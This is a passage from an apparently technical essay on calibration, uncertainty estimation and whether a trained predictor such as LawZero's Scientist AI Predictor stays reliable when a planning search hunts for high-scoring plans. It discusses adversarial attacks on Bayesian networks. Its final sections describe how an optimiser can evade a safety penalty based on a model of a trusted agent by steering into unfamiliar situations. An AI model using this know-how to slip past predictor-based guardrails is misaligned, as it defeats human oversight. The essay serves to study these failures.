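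A multicalibrated predictor has to be calibrated within every group in a specified family of groups, and the groups may overlap. Let p(x) be the true probability for case x. For every group S in the family and every predicted value v, the predictor must satisfy

|average of p(x) over the cases in S with prediction v − v| ≤ α,

apart from a small share of cases. If the family includes "plans that use little water", the predictor can no longer rate those plans at 0.9 when nearly all of them fail.

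To train a multicalibrated predictor, the algorithm searches for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, for any comparison set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor is almost as accurate as the best one in the set.

The true probabilities are multicalibrated for every family of groups, but a learned predictor can only be multicalibrated for some families. Membership in each group must be computable by a chosen type of procedure, such as checking four attributes or running a small decision tree, and each group must make up at least a share γ of the population. Accuracy on every subgroup, however small, would essentially require perfect predictions.

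The number of examples that guarantees success grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the data required, but shrinking the smallest group from 1 per cent of the population to 0.01 per cent increases it a thousandfold. Computing time can also be a problem, because it grows with the number of groups unless they have structure the algorithm can exploit.

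Multicalibration would therefore protect an operator who adds a second criterion to a search among familiar plans, if enough recorded plans meet that criterion. It offers little protection for plans that no farm has tried, because they make up almost none of the population that the examples come from, so any group of them falls below γ. An attacker would get more dependable predictions within the well-supported region, but the region would not be much larger.

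### Calibration for decisions

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) start from the needs of people who use predictions. In their example, a hospital buys a system that predicts skin diseases from images, and has to decide whom to treat. The hospital wants to know that it couldn't get better results by acting on the predictions as if its priorities were different, and it wants to know in advance how bad its mistakes will be.

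Decision calibration gives the hospital both. Each decision rule, or way of acting on the predictions, has a predicted loss, which anyone can calculate by assuming the predictions are right, and a true loss, which emerges later. A predictor is decision-calibrated for a set of users if the two losses are equal on average for every combination of loss function and decision rule in the set. This is close to what Smith and Winkler's result gives a planner, because the hospital's decisions lead, on average, to the loss it expected.

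Guaranteeing this for every possible user would take far too much data when there are many disease categories. Zhao and colleagues show that a reasonable amount is enough if each user chooses from a limited number of actions, such as treating and not treating. Their algorithm only has to check the average prediction error among the cases that lead to each action.

They tested this on a set of skin images with seven categories. The hospital's true loss was usually much greater than the predicted loss before the correction, and almost matched it afterwards. The correction took about five steps and slightly improved the classifier's accuracy. It also helped on a set of everyday images with 1,000 categories, but less.

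*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) finds that checking for decision calibration can take too much computation even when each user has only two actions. It proposes smoother versions of decision calibration that ignore abrupt changes in how a user responds to a prediction.

A search fits this framework if we treat each plan as a patient and the two actions as "try" and "discard". One limit is that the decision may depend only on the prediction, so the guarantee doesn't cover a station whose decision also depends on how much water a plan needs. Zhao and colleagues refer readers to multicalibration for such cases.

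Second, the guarantee allows a small error ε, averaged over all plans. If the station tries only a share s of them, the average error among those plans can be roughly as large as ε/s. With an ε of 0.01, this limit is about 0.02 if the station tries half of the plans, but about 10 if it tries a thousandth of them, which is too large to be useful.

Finally, decision calibration applies to averages over a population, not to individual cases. Zhao and colleagues stress that a hospital can rely on it for its patients as a group but can't promise any one patient a good result. Similarly, an operator who runs a long search and carries out only the winning plan can't rely on it to promise a good result from that plan.

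## What do planners gain from knowing where a model is uncertain?

A predictor can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the plan a search selects. A planner would benefit from knowing how far off the prediction for each plan might be. Control researchers have worked on such estimates for decades, and Schneider used them in 1996 to keep a simulated cart away from states with little data. The estimates often make plans work better in reality, but the gains vary widely, and researchers disagree about why some of the best-known methods work.

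### How to estimate epistemic uncertainty

Two common tools are Gaussian processes and ensembles. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, and expresses this as a correlation. Suppose that before any trials, the station's uncertainty about each plan's yield has a variance of 1, and the yields of two plans have a correlation of ρ. If the station measures one yield exactly, the variance for the other falls to 1 − ρ². The remaining variance is 0.19 for a close variant with ρ = 0.9, but 0.99 for a very different plan with ρ = 0.1, which means the station has learned almost nothing about the very different plan.

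Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, note that Gaussian processes separate epistemic uncertainty from random noise and work well with little data. They are harder to use with large data sets, because the time needed to compute exact answers grows with the cube of the number of data points.

Ensembles cope better with large problems. To build one, researchers train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the data constrain them and to differ elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as the uncertainty estimate:

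U(s, a) = standard deviation of μ₁(s, a), …, μ_N(s, a),

where μᵢ(s, a) is network i's prediction for action a in state s. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained an ensemble on data about only one of two options. The networks disagreed about ten times as much on the option without data.

Disagreement among the networks is a rougher measure of uncertainty than a Gaussian process gives, according to *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024). The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, and a planner's search may find the cases where they do.

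### Three rules for choosing a plan

A planner can average over the plausible models, penalise uncertainty or seek it out. Write J(f, π) for the value of policy π under model f, and D for the data. A planner that averages chooses

argmax over π of E[J(f, π) | D].

A planner that penalises uncertainty replaces each reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λU(s, a),

where a larger λ means more caution. An optimistic planner gives each policy the benefit of the doubt and chooses

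argmax over π of the highest J(f, π) among all plausible f.

The table applies simple versions of these rules to three invented wheat plans. The penalized score subtracts the disagreement from the average, with λ = 1, and the optimistic score adds it.

| | Familiar plan | Modified plan | Novel plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of success | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Disagreement between networks | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
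| Score with penalty | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Optimistic score | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Averaging selects the modified plan, the penalty selects the familiar one and optimism selects the novel one. If the station has a single attempt and the ensemble approximates the posterior well, averaging is the best rule, and the plan it selects should do as well as predicted. The penalty protects against a poor ensemble. Optimism makes sense only if the station can learn from a failure and try again.

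### What the early methods achieved

The best-known method that averages over a Gaussian process is PILCO (2011), and the best-known one that averages over an ensemble of networks is PETS (2018). Curi and colleagues explain that one version of PETS draws a new network at every simulated step, while another keeps the same network for a whole run.

Whether the planner keeps one network for a whole run or redraws it at every step affects how uncertain a long plan appears. Suppose the networks' predictions differ by a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, and the differences add up. After 100 steps, the standard deviation across runs is 1 if each run keeps one network, but only 0.1 if the planner redraws the network at every step, because the differences partly cancel.

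Bayrooti and colleagues report that single networks tend to overfit early in training, and that methods such as PETS did better by allowing for uncertainty. In a more recent experiment on 12 data sets of simulated walking and running, Ni and colleagues' method scored higher with larger ensembles, averaging 65.9 with five networks, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

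PILCO and PETS collect new data as they learn. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, use only a fixed set of records, as the Scientist AI Predictor does during a search. MOPO subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the uncertainty, while MOReL ends a simulated run with a penalty when the run enters an unknown state.

MOPO averages 70.3 on the same 12 data sets, compared with 36.5 for imitating the recorded behaviour, according to figures collected in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The best cautious method in Ni and colleagues' later comparison reached 83.6. Sims and colleagues also ran the underlying procedure without any penalty on one walking task, where it performed poorly and its estimates of future reward grew exponentially during training.

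### Do penalties correct model error?

The usual explanation for that failure is model exploitation, but Sims and colleagues think the main cause lies elsewhere. Methods like MOPO start from a recorded state, simulate only a few steps and use a learned value function, Q, to estimate the rewards that would follow. They train Q with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The value at s′ therefore helps to set the value at s.

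Some states are so far from the recorded ones that the policy can reach them only in the last step of a simulated run. These edge-of-reach states appear in the value update as the next state s′ but never as the current state s, so training uses their values without correcting them. If one of these values starts out too high, training doesn't lower it, and the policy learns to head for that state.

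Sims and colleagues tested whether model error was the whole problem by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. The simulator makes no errors, so penalties based on model uncertainty drop to zero. If model error were the whole problem, performance should have improved, but the score of MOBILE, a newer penalty method, fell by more than 80 per cent on five of nine data sets. On one of them, for a walking robot, it fell from 115.2 to 7.7. The losses were much smaller on the running task Halfcheetah, and on one data set there was no loss.

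Two further results support the explanation. The rewards in the simulated runs stayed below 10, but they would have had to be around 100 million to account for the inflated values. In a small test environment, correcting the values of 0.4 per cent of the states solved the problem completely.

Sims and colleagues' own method, RAVL, trains several value functions and uses their lowest estimate at s′. With the perfect model, it scored 103.5 on the data set where MOBILE had scored 7.7. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because states with high model uncertainty also tend to be at the edge of reach.

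The experiment shows that these methods can fail without any model error, but not that model error is harmless. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the learned models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and that model error and the edge-of-reach problem may occur together elsewhere. Their explanation also requires a learned value function. Tian's planners had none and compared the predicted outcome directly with the goal, yet they still replaced working plans with failing ones. The crop trial's loop has no learned value function either, so the edge-of-reach problem gives no reason to expect less model exploitation there.

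### Good plans that a penalty rejects

A penalty on uncertainty counts against an unfamiliar plan whether the plan is good or bad. Ni and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses between two options over 100 rounds. The known option gives a reward half the time, and there are no data on the other. If the penalty is large enough, the agent always takes the known option, however good the other one is.

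Without the penalty, the agent tries the unknown option for a while and then settles on whichever option seems better. Suppose it always tries the unknown option ten times and then makes the right choice. If that option pays out 90 per cent of the time, the agent expects 90 payouts, while the cautious agent expects 50. If it pays out only 10 per cent of the time, the agent without the penalty expects 46. In this example, caution therefore saves four payouts when the unknown option is bad but loses 40 when it is good.

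Ni and colleagues build on this with NEUBAY, which averages over 100 models without penalising uncertainty. Each simulated run uses one model from start to finish. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to use early results to work out what kind of environment it is in and adjust.

NEUBAY has no penalty to prevent inflated values, so it uses much longer simulations instead. After H simulated steps, the value function's contribution to the estimate is multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 after five steps but only 0.08 after 256, so estimates from long simulations depend mostly on simulated rewards. Ni and colleagues expect these rewards to be less biased than the value function.

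NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide when to stop a simulation. A run ends when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Many runs lasted 64 to 512 steps under this rule. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average score on the walking and running tasks dropped from 80.1 to 22.5. Shorter simulations can therefore lower scores, even though they accumulate less model error.

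They also added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged.

| Average score | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (12 data sets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| The same robots, narrower data (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

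Caution produced some large gains that the averages don't show. On one data set for the one-legged hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison is also biased against the penalty, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings to suit NEUBAY without one.

NEUBAY scored slightly lower than the best cautious methods that also learn a model on the walking and running tasks (80.1 against 83.6), and much lower in the mazes (28.8 against 64.9 over all six maze data sets). It had the highest average score on seven of 33 data sets. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 data sets of mostly poor behaviour, but on only three of the 15 with better behaviour and narrow coverage. So a planner has most to gain from dropping the penalty when the recorded behaviour is poor, since there is little reason to stay close to it.

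These results are hard to apply without access to the real environment. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each data set by testing the finished policies in that environment, as is customary in this field. The policy's memory also helps only if feedback arrives while there is still time to adjust. A robot gets feedback at every step, but a station that learns only at harvest whether a plan worked has to wait a year to use that feedback.

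### Looking for uncertainty in order to learn

When real trials are possible, both penalties and averaging can keep a planner from discovering that a good plan works. Curi and colleagues give the example of a motor that has to swing a pendulum upright. The planner gets a reward only when the pendulum is near the top, and every movement reduces its total reward. At first, the swing-up has a low chance of success under the average model, so the planner leaves the pendulum hanging and never collects the data that would show how to swing it up.

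Their optimistic method, H-UCRL, plans with the model

f(s, a) = μ(s, a) + βσ(s, a)η(s, a), with each component of η between −1 and 1.

Here μ is the average prediction, σ is its uncertainty and β sets the width of the error bars. The planner chooses η along with its actions, as if it could pick the most favourable outcome within the error bars at every step. It then carries out the actions in the real environment and updates the model with the result. If the plan fails, the error bars shrink for the states and actions it tried, and the planner tries something else.

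With no penalty for movement, every method in the comparison solved the pendulum task. At a penalty of 0.1, the averaging planner succeeded only sometimes, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded reliably. Optimism made no difference on two robot-arm tasks where the rewards guided the planner all the way to the goal. Bayrooti and colleagues extend optimism to cases where the planner also has to learn the rewards, and find that it helps most when rewards are rare or actions are heavily penalized.

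A more recent example is a robot that has to find a fridge in a simulated kitchen. In Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026)'s *EpicWorldModel*, the model generates several possible futures for each sequence of actions. The planner minimises

distance between the predicted futures and the goal − βU,

where U is now the variance between those futures. The second term rewards the robot for looking in places where the fridge might be.

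In 60 attempts, a model that predicted only one future succeeded 45 per cent of the time. Predicting several futures raised this to 72 per cent, and adding a reward for seeking out uncertainty raised it to 80 per cent, so most of the improvement came from representing the uncertainty. In a breakdown of 39 attempts, the reward helped when the fridge was mostly hidden at the start, raising successes from one to five out of six. When the fridge was in full view, successes fell slightly, from 21 to 19 out of 22. These samples are small, and the uncertainty is about what the robot can't see, not about whether the model has enough training data.

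An optimistic planner picks plans because they might be much better than the evidence suggests. Most of these plans will fall short, but each failure improves the next plan. A planner that can't run trials can't learn this way, so for it optimism would just be deliberate model exploitation. An attacker using this method would therefore need to be able to fail repeatedly without being stopped.

### When should a planner trust the winning plan?

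A planner can also use uncertainty to decide whether to act on a plan at all. In Tran and Yu (2026)'s *Second Thoughts*, a robot has a learned policy and a planner that suggests alternatives. The robot follows the suggestion only if

average simulated return of the plan − average simulated return of the policy > 2s,

where s is the standard deviation of the policy's return over repeated simulations. Tran and Yu calculate both averages from new simulations, because the search has already selected the plan for doing well in the old ones.

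They used this rule while the robots were learning and then tested the policies without the planner. On three difficult manipulation tasks, the policies succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the robots had followed every suggestion from the planner during training. But running new simulations with the same model only corrects for plans that scored well by chance. If the model consistently overrates a plan, the new simulations will overrate it too.

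Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, instead check how well the training data cover the planner's choices. Their method, CURE, compares the planner with every fixed action b, such as always pushing a block to the left. It certifies a model for planning if, for every b,

predicted gain over b − ε × support gap > −τ,

where ε is the model's typical error on recorded cases and τ is a small tolerance. The support gap is large if the planner or b relies on actions that are rare in the data.

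Suppose the planner always takes one action, and that action makes up a share p of the data while b makes up a share q. The support gap is then √(1/p + 1/q). If both shares are one half, the gap is 2. With an ε of 0.05, the certificate subtracts 0.1 from the predicted gain, so a predicted gain of 0.3 passes. If the planner's action makes up only 0.5 per cent of the data, the gap is about 14.2 and the certificate subtracts 0.71. The same predicted gain now fails, even though the model's typical error hasn't changed.

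Kim and colleagues tested CURE on models that predict the results of a robot's actions as video. They measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. In a simulated block-pushing task, the 22 per cent of decisions that passed a version of the certificate for single decisions had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Picture quality was a poor guide, as the 22 per cent with the best-quality videos had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

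The certificate is much harder to obtain for unfamiliar actions. The share of decisions that passed fell from 37 per cent when a quarter of the training clips departed from the robot's usual action to 4 per cent when only 0.5 per cent did. With so few of these clips, searching more than 16 candidates didn't help either, and regret stayed at about 0.75.

Adding 300 clips of the actions missing from the data did reduce regret, from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 clips from situations where the model was most uncertain reduced it only to 0.38, no better than adding more clips of the robot's usual behaviour. So a model's uncertainty can be a worse guide to what to test next than a count of what the data contain. Choosing actions at random did almost as well as CURE, with a regret of 0.31, but only because nearly every action lacked data.

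Kim and colleagues also compared CURE with penalties, averaging over four sets of tasks. When 5 per cent of the clips departed from the usual action, the standard planner had a regret of 0.257. Subtracting a penalty based on one model's spread gave 0.276, and a cautious score from ten models gave 0.236. CURE, which also adjusts the training and runs more simulations where the data can support them, gave 0.178. The penalties may have helped little because the standard planner already favoured actions that were common in the data.

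CURE requires the frequency of each action in the data. This frequency can be found for a single choice from a short list, but a plan with many steps may be a combination that the data don't contain. The certificate then fails, and the operator has to run a trial.

### The same methods work for any goal

These methods work whether or not the goal is a good one, so their uncertainty estimates would help an attacker avoid failed attempts as much as they help a station avoid failed harvests. An ensemble's disagreement, U(s, a), depends only on the state and the action, so an operator can train the ensemble once and combine it with any reward. CURE's error estimate does depend on the goal, but anyone with the data can recalculate it for a new one.

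An operator of the Scientist AI Predictor would get the averaging rule without extra work, because the posterior probability is already an average over theories. A penalty or an optimistic score would take more effort, since a single probability doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. But the operator could find out by asking the Predictor how a success on one plot would change the probability of success on a similar plot.

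Suppose a plan has a 0.55 chance of working on either of two such plots. If the uncertainty is all due to chance events that affect each plot separately, a success on the first plot leaves the odds on the second at 0.55. If it comes from not knowing how good the plan is, a success on the first plot raises them. In general,

variance due to epistemic uncertainty = first probability × (second probability − first probability),

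where the second probability assumes that the first plot succeeded. If that probability is 0.71, the variance is about 0.09 and the standard deviation 0.3, as for the novel plan in the table. An operator could use such questions to decide which plans to avoid and which to test first, provided that the Predictor's answers remain reliable for the unusual plans that a search turns up.

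## Does a trained predictor's confidence hold up under search?

An ideal Bayesian predictor would not expect to overrate the winner of a search, but LawZero's Predictor would be a trained network that only approximates this ideal. LawZero argues that such a network will rarely be confident without good reason. "Rarely" means rarely among the questions the Predictor receives in use, and a search can change which questions it receives.

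### The world, the ideal posterior and the network

Bengio and colleagues define P*, the unknown probabilities that describe how the world actually behaves, in addition to the ideal posterior Pₙ and the trained network's answers Q.

Suppose a wheat plan would succeed on one plot in ten. The station has little data on plans of this kind, so the ideal posterior is 0.3. The network approximates that posterior poorly for such an unusual question and returns 0.85. More computing power could bring the network's answer down to 0.3, but getting from there to 0.1 would take more data.

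More data can close that remaining gap only if one of the Predictor's theories is correct. Bengio and colleagues think this requirement is reasonable because natural language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model. They also require that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones.

### What epistemic caution means

For its accuracy claim, LawZero treats the Predictor as a classifier with three answers: "true" if the probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. LawZero claims that the Predictor will rarely answer "true" or "false" when the ideal posterior gives that answer a much lower probability.

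To make this precise, Bengio and colleagues choose a number ρ between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails on a query if

Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 but Pₙ(y | x) < 1 − ρ,

or if

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 but Pₙ(y | x) > ρ.

With ρ = 0.2, the Predictor fails if it gives a plan a probability above 0.9 when the ideal posterior is below 0.8, or a probability below 0.1 when the ideal posterior is above 0.2. For the wheat plan above, the Predictor gives 0.85 and the ideal posterior is 0.3. This is not a failure at ρ = 0.2, because 0.85 is below the 0.9 limit, but it is a failure at ρ = 0.4, where the limits are 0.8 for the Predictor and 0.6 for the ideal posterior.

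A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of queries on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues. That share depends on how often each query comes up, so Bengio and colleagues define a query distribution λₙ, which is the distribution of valid queries that the run-time process of choosing queries produces after training.

The definition ignores some errors that matter to a planner. It counts an overrated plan as a failure only if the plan's score is above 0.5. If the Predictor gives a plan 0.4 when its ideal probability is 0.01, it has overrated the plan fortyfold, but this is not a failure for any ρ. An attacker with a very difficult goal might be willing to try a plan with a score of 0.4.

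The assumption behind the claim covers such errors. The claim assumes that for some margin δₜ that shrinks to zero during training, the share of queries on which Q and Pₙ differ by more than δₜ also shrinks to zero. Caution follows because every failure involves a difference of more than ρ/2, so once δₜ is below ρ/2, all failures are among the queries whose share is shrinking. The proof is sound, but it adds little to the assumption that training converges in this way.

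Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory failing when an experiment tests new conditions. They expect such queries to become rarer with training, and suggest extra caution where safety is at stake.

Bengio (2025) put the claim more simply in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) He said the Predictor might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, but people could trust it when it was confident. He added that this holds only in the limit, as data and computing power increase.

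### How a search changes the query distribution

The guarantee concerns a share of queries, but a planner does not choose its queries at random. It evaluates variants of plans that scored well earlier, then acts on the plan with the highest score. The 2026 paper does not discuss this case, so what follows is inferred from its definitions.

If λₙ describes ordinary questions from farmers and scientists, we can infer little from the guarantee about the Predictor's reliability during a search. Plans that make up a millionth of ordinary questions could make up most of a search's last round. The Predictor could fail on all of them and still have a failure rate of about one in a million under λₙ.

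We could instead count the search as part of the run-time process that chooses queries, so that λₙ includes the search's queries. The definition seems to allow this, but there are two problems. First, the search's queries depend on the Predictor's answers, so their distribution changes whenever further training changes the Predictor, whereas the assumption uses a single distribution throughout training. Second, as with calibration on average, a low failure rate across all of a search's queries is little evidence that the Predictor is reliable on the one plan the search selects.

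Elsewhere in the paper, in a proof about statements that can be deduced from the data, Bengio and colleagues state a stronger form of convergence, in which Q approaches Pₙ on every individual query as training resources grow. This would eventually include any plan a search might find, but some queries may need much more training than others. For example, the Predictor could be wrong only about query 1 after the first stage of training, only about query 2 after the second, and so on. Its answer to each query would eventually be correct and stay correct, but a thorough search could still find an error at every stage.

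With queries of limited length and a finite vocabulary, this list of errors would have to end, but it would be extremely long. A vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100, so knowing that the list ends gives no practical assurance.

Bengio and colleagues list adversarial queries, which are designed to make the Predictor fail, as outside the paper's scope. In the conclusion, they say they expect partial robustness to such queries for two reasons. The Predictor treats a hidden instruction in a document as something that somebody wrote, so it has no reason to obey the instruction. It also treats a false record in the training data as evidence that somebody made a claim, which has to compete with other explanations.

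Neither reason applies to the crop trial's loop, whose queries need not contain any hidden instructions or false records. Each query is a genuine question about a sequence of farming steps, unusual only in how the loop produced it. Bengio did recognise a related problem in the discussion after his talk. When asked how the Predictor would fit into a larger system, he said its designers would have to make sure that AI agents don't exploit adversarial attacks on a guardrail built from the Predictor. He said he had plans for this but did not describe them.

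### How many errors would a search meet?

Suppose the Predictor is confidently wrong about one query in a million. If an operator asks a million random questions, the chance of meeting at least one such error is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The chance is about 1 per cent with ten thousand random questions, the number used in the crop trial, and nearly 100 per cent with ten million.

A guided search can find errors much sooner. If variants of overrated plans tend to be overrated too, keeping the highest scorers increases the share of overrated plans in each round. If that share started at one in a million and doubled each round, it would reach about one in a thousand after ten rounds and about half after 19. In a real search it could grow faster or slower, and it might not grow at all if the errors are isolated and neighbouring plans score badly.

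Meeting an error doesn't do much harm if most of the high-scoring plans are good. What matters to an operator is the share of hits that are real, where a hit is any plan that the Predictor confidently says will work. If the Predictor recognises every working plan,

share of real hits = g/(g + f),

where g is the share of all plans that work and f is the share that the Predictor wrongly rates as working.

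If f, the share of failing plans that the Predictor wrongly approves, is one in a million, a search through 100 million plans produces about 100 false hits. If one plan in 100,000 works, the search also finds about 1,000 real hits, so 91 per cent of the hits are real. If only one plan in 100 million works, it finds about one real hit, so about 1 per cent are real. The Predictor is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second an operator would have to try about 51 hits on average to find the plan that works.

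The table shows how the share of real hits changes as the Predictor improves.

| Share of plans that work | 1 in a million falsely rated | 1 in 10 million falsely rated | 1 in 100 million falsely rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The natural limit is therefore strongest for goals that very few plans can achieve. For easier goals, false hits cause little trouble, even with the worst predictor in the table. An attacker with a difficult goal would waste most of their attempts, which is a serious obstacle if each attempt is slow, expensive or likely to attract attention.

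The formula assumes that the search is equally likely to find real and false hits. If errors are more common among unusual plans and the search drifts towards those plans, a smaller share of its hits will be real than the table shows. But false hits may be easier to eliminate than their number implies. If the 100 false hits are variants of five bad ideas, an attacker who recognised this could find the real hit in at most six trials by testing one plan of each kind.

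An ideal predictor that couldn't distinguish the real hit from the 100 false ones would assign each of the 101 candidates a probability of about 0.01. The attacker would face the same odds but would know them in advance.

### Uncertainty estimates on shifted data

Whether a trained network gives such warnings depends on how its uncertainty estimates behave away from the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared common methods for estimating uncertainty on images, text and online advertising data. They tested each trained model on data that differed more and more from the training set. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity.

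One method was temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence to match its accuracy on examples held back from training. If the network is right in only 80 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 90 per cent, temperature scaling lowers its confidence. Another method was an ensemble of ten networks.

Ovadia and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates of every method they tested got worse as the data shifted. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary data and small shifts, but its calibration error on photographs grew considerably as the distortion increased. When they randomly replaced some of the entries in the advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction.

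In one test, networks trained on handwritten digits also had to classify images that belonged to none of the classes they had learned. An ideal predictor would have spread its probability over many classes, but most of the methods tested confidently chose one.

Ensembles did best on most measures and were more robust to shifted data, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. An ensemble's larger size does not fully explain its advantage. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their individual image networks, accuracy and calibration under moderate or severe distortion did not improve.

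The networks in the 2019 comparison are small and old by current standards, but the 2026 experiments on world models by Tian, Kim and their colleagues give similar reasons for caution. None of these experiments tested a system trained as LawZero proposes, but they show that a developer cannot assume a predictor that is well calibrated on usual queries will be well calibrated on unusual ones. The 2019 comparison may understate the problem for a planner, because Ovadia and colleagues did not choose their distortions to fool any particular network.

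### Bayesian networks under deliberate attack

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested Bayesian neural networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to fool a model. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions that different weights give. Several earlier papers had claimed that this makes it naturally resistant to adversarial examples.

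The attack starts with an ordinary image and looks for a small change that makes the network's average prediction as wrong as possible. In symbols, it looks for

the change η that maximises loss(x + η), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

The attacker in these tests knew everything about the network and could calculate which way to change each pixel. At each step, the attack averaged over ten samples from the network's distribution.

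For their most exact Bayesian networks, Feng and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that would reproduce the posterior exactly if it ran forever. HMC is practical only for networks with at most a few hundred thousand parameters. A small HMC network classified handwritten digits with 99.3 per cent accuracy. A one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 21.4 per cent, and a 40-step attack to 0.6 per cent. An ordinary network of the same design fell to 1.1 per cent under the 40-step attack, so the Bayesian method gave no protection against it.

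The networks could still have been useful if they had been uncertain about the altered images. To check this, Feng and colleagues discarded the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest, averaging over every discard rate from 0 to 99 per cent. When half of the images are attacked and all of those fool the network, discarding at random scores 50 per cent and discarding all the attacked images first scores 87.5. The final column below shows scores under an attack that first looks for a wrong answer and then tries to make the network confident in it. FSVI is a leading approximate method.

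| | No images altered | Half with random noise | Half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, HMC | 99.98% | 99.95% | 60.2% |
| Digits, FSVI | 99.98% | 98.8% | 17.5% |
| Clothing, HMC | 98.99% | 98.8% | 41.3% |
| Clothing, FSVI | 98.6% | 97.9% | 24.2% |

The attack ruined most of the scores, while random noise of about the same size hardly affected them. A guarantee that holds for typical queries therefore need not hold for the queries that an optimiser finds. HMC held up best, which suggests that a more exact posterior helps, but on the clothing images even its uncertainty estimates were worse than having none.

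The HMC result is consistent with the proof that an ideal Bayesian predictor is safe from the optimizer's curse, because that proof only covers what the predictor should expect by its own probabilities. A prior over a network's internal settings need not reflect the fact that a 3 still looks like a 3 after a faint pattern of dots is added. Some of the errors may therefore come from the exact posterior, and a better approximation wouldn't remove those. A prior over scientific theories, as in LawZero's design, might do much better, but nobody has tested that.

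An attack on an image classifier is also a harsher test than a search for a plan, because the attacker deliberately looks for errors, while a planner searches for a plan that works and runs into errors only as a side effect. This happened when Tian's planners found plans that resembled adversarial examples. Someone who sees only the Predictor's answers also has to try variants of a plan, because they can't calculate directly how to change it.

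The choice of model to guide the search also matters. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found that a Bayesian network was significantly more robust to attacks designed for a different, ordinary network. A search guided by another model may therefore find fewer of the Predictor's errors. The Predictor's own scores guide the crop trial's loop, so the trial doesn't get this benefit.

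### When open-mindedness is the problem

An optimiser can also take advantage of a Bayesian predictor that makes no errors. Suppose a program manages a farm and tries to maximise the harvest. As a precaution, it is allowed to take only actions that a model of a trusted agronomist gives a probability of at least 1 per cent.

The model was trained on thousands of the agronomist's decisions about ordinary fields. On those fields, it gives flooding the plot a probability of one in 100,000, so the rule blocks it. Then the program plants an unfamiliar crop on a soil that the agronomist has never worked with. The model's predictions are less certain there, so it gives flooding a probability of 2 per cent, and the rule allows it. The agronomist might never flood a plot in either case. If the program gains from flooding, it has an incentive to create the unfamiliar situation first.

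In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) consider agents that maximise a reward but are penalised for departing from a predictive model of a trusted policy. They argue formally that if the model is Bayesian, the penalty does not reliably control a very capable agent, because the model's predictions of what the trusted policy would do in unprecedented situations have to remain uncertain.

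In the farm example, the ideal posterior probability may be exactly 2 per cent, in which case more computing power would not help. The fault is in a rule that treats a possibility that can't be ruled out as permission. An attacker who only wants accurate scores for plans gains less from this, because if an unfamiliar plan gets 2 per cent for lack of evidence, plans with that score should work about one time in fifty.

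### Would more computing power and caution be enough?

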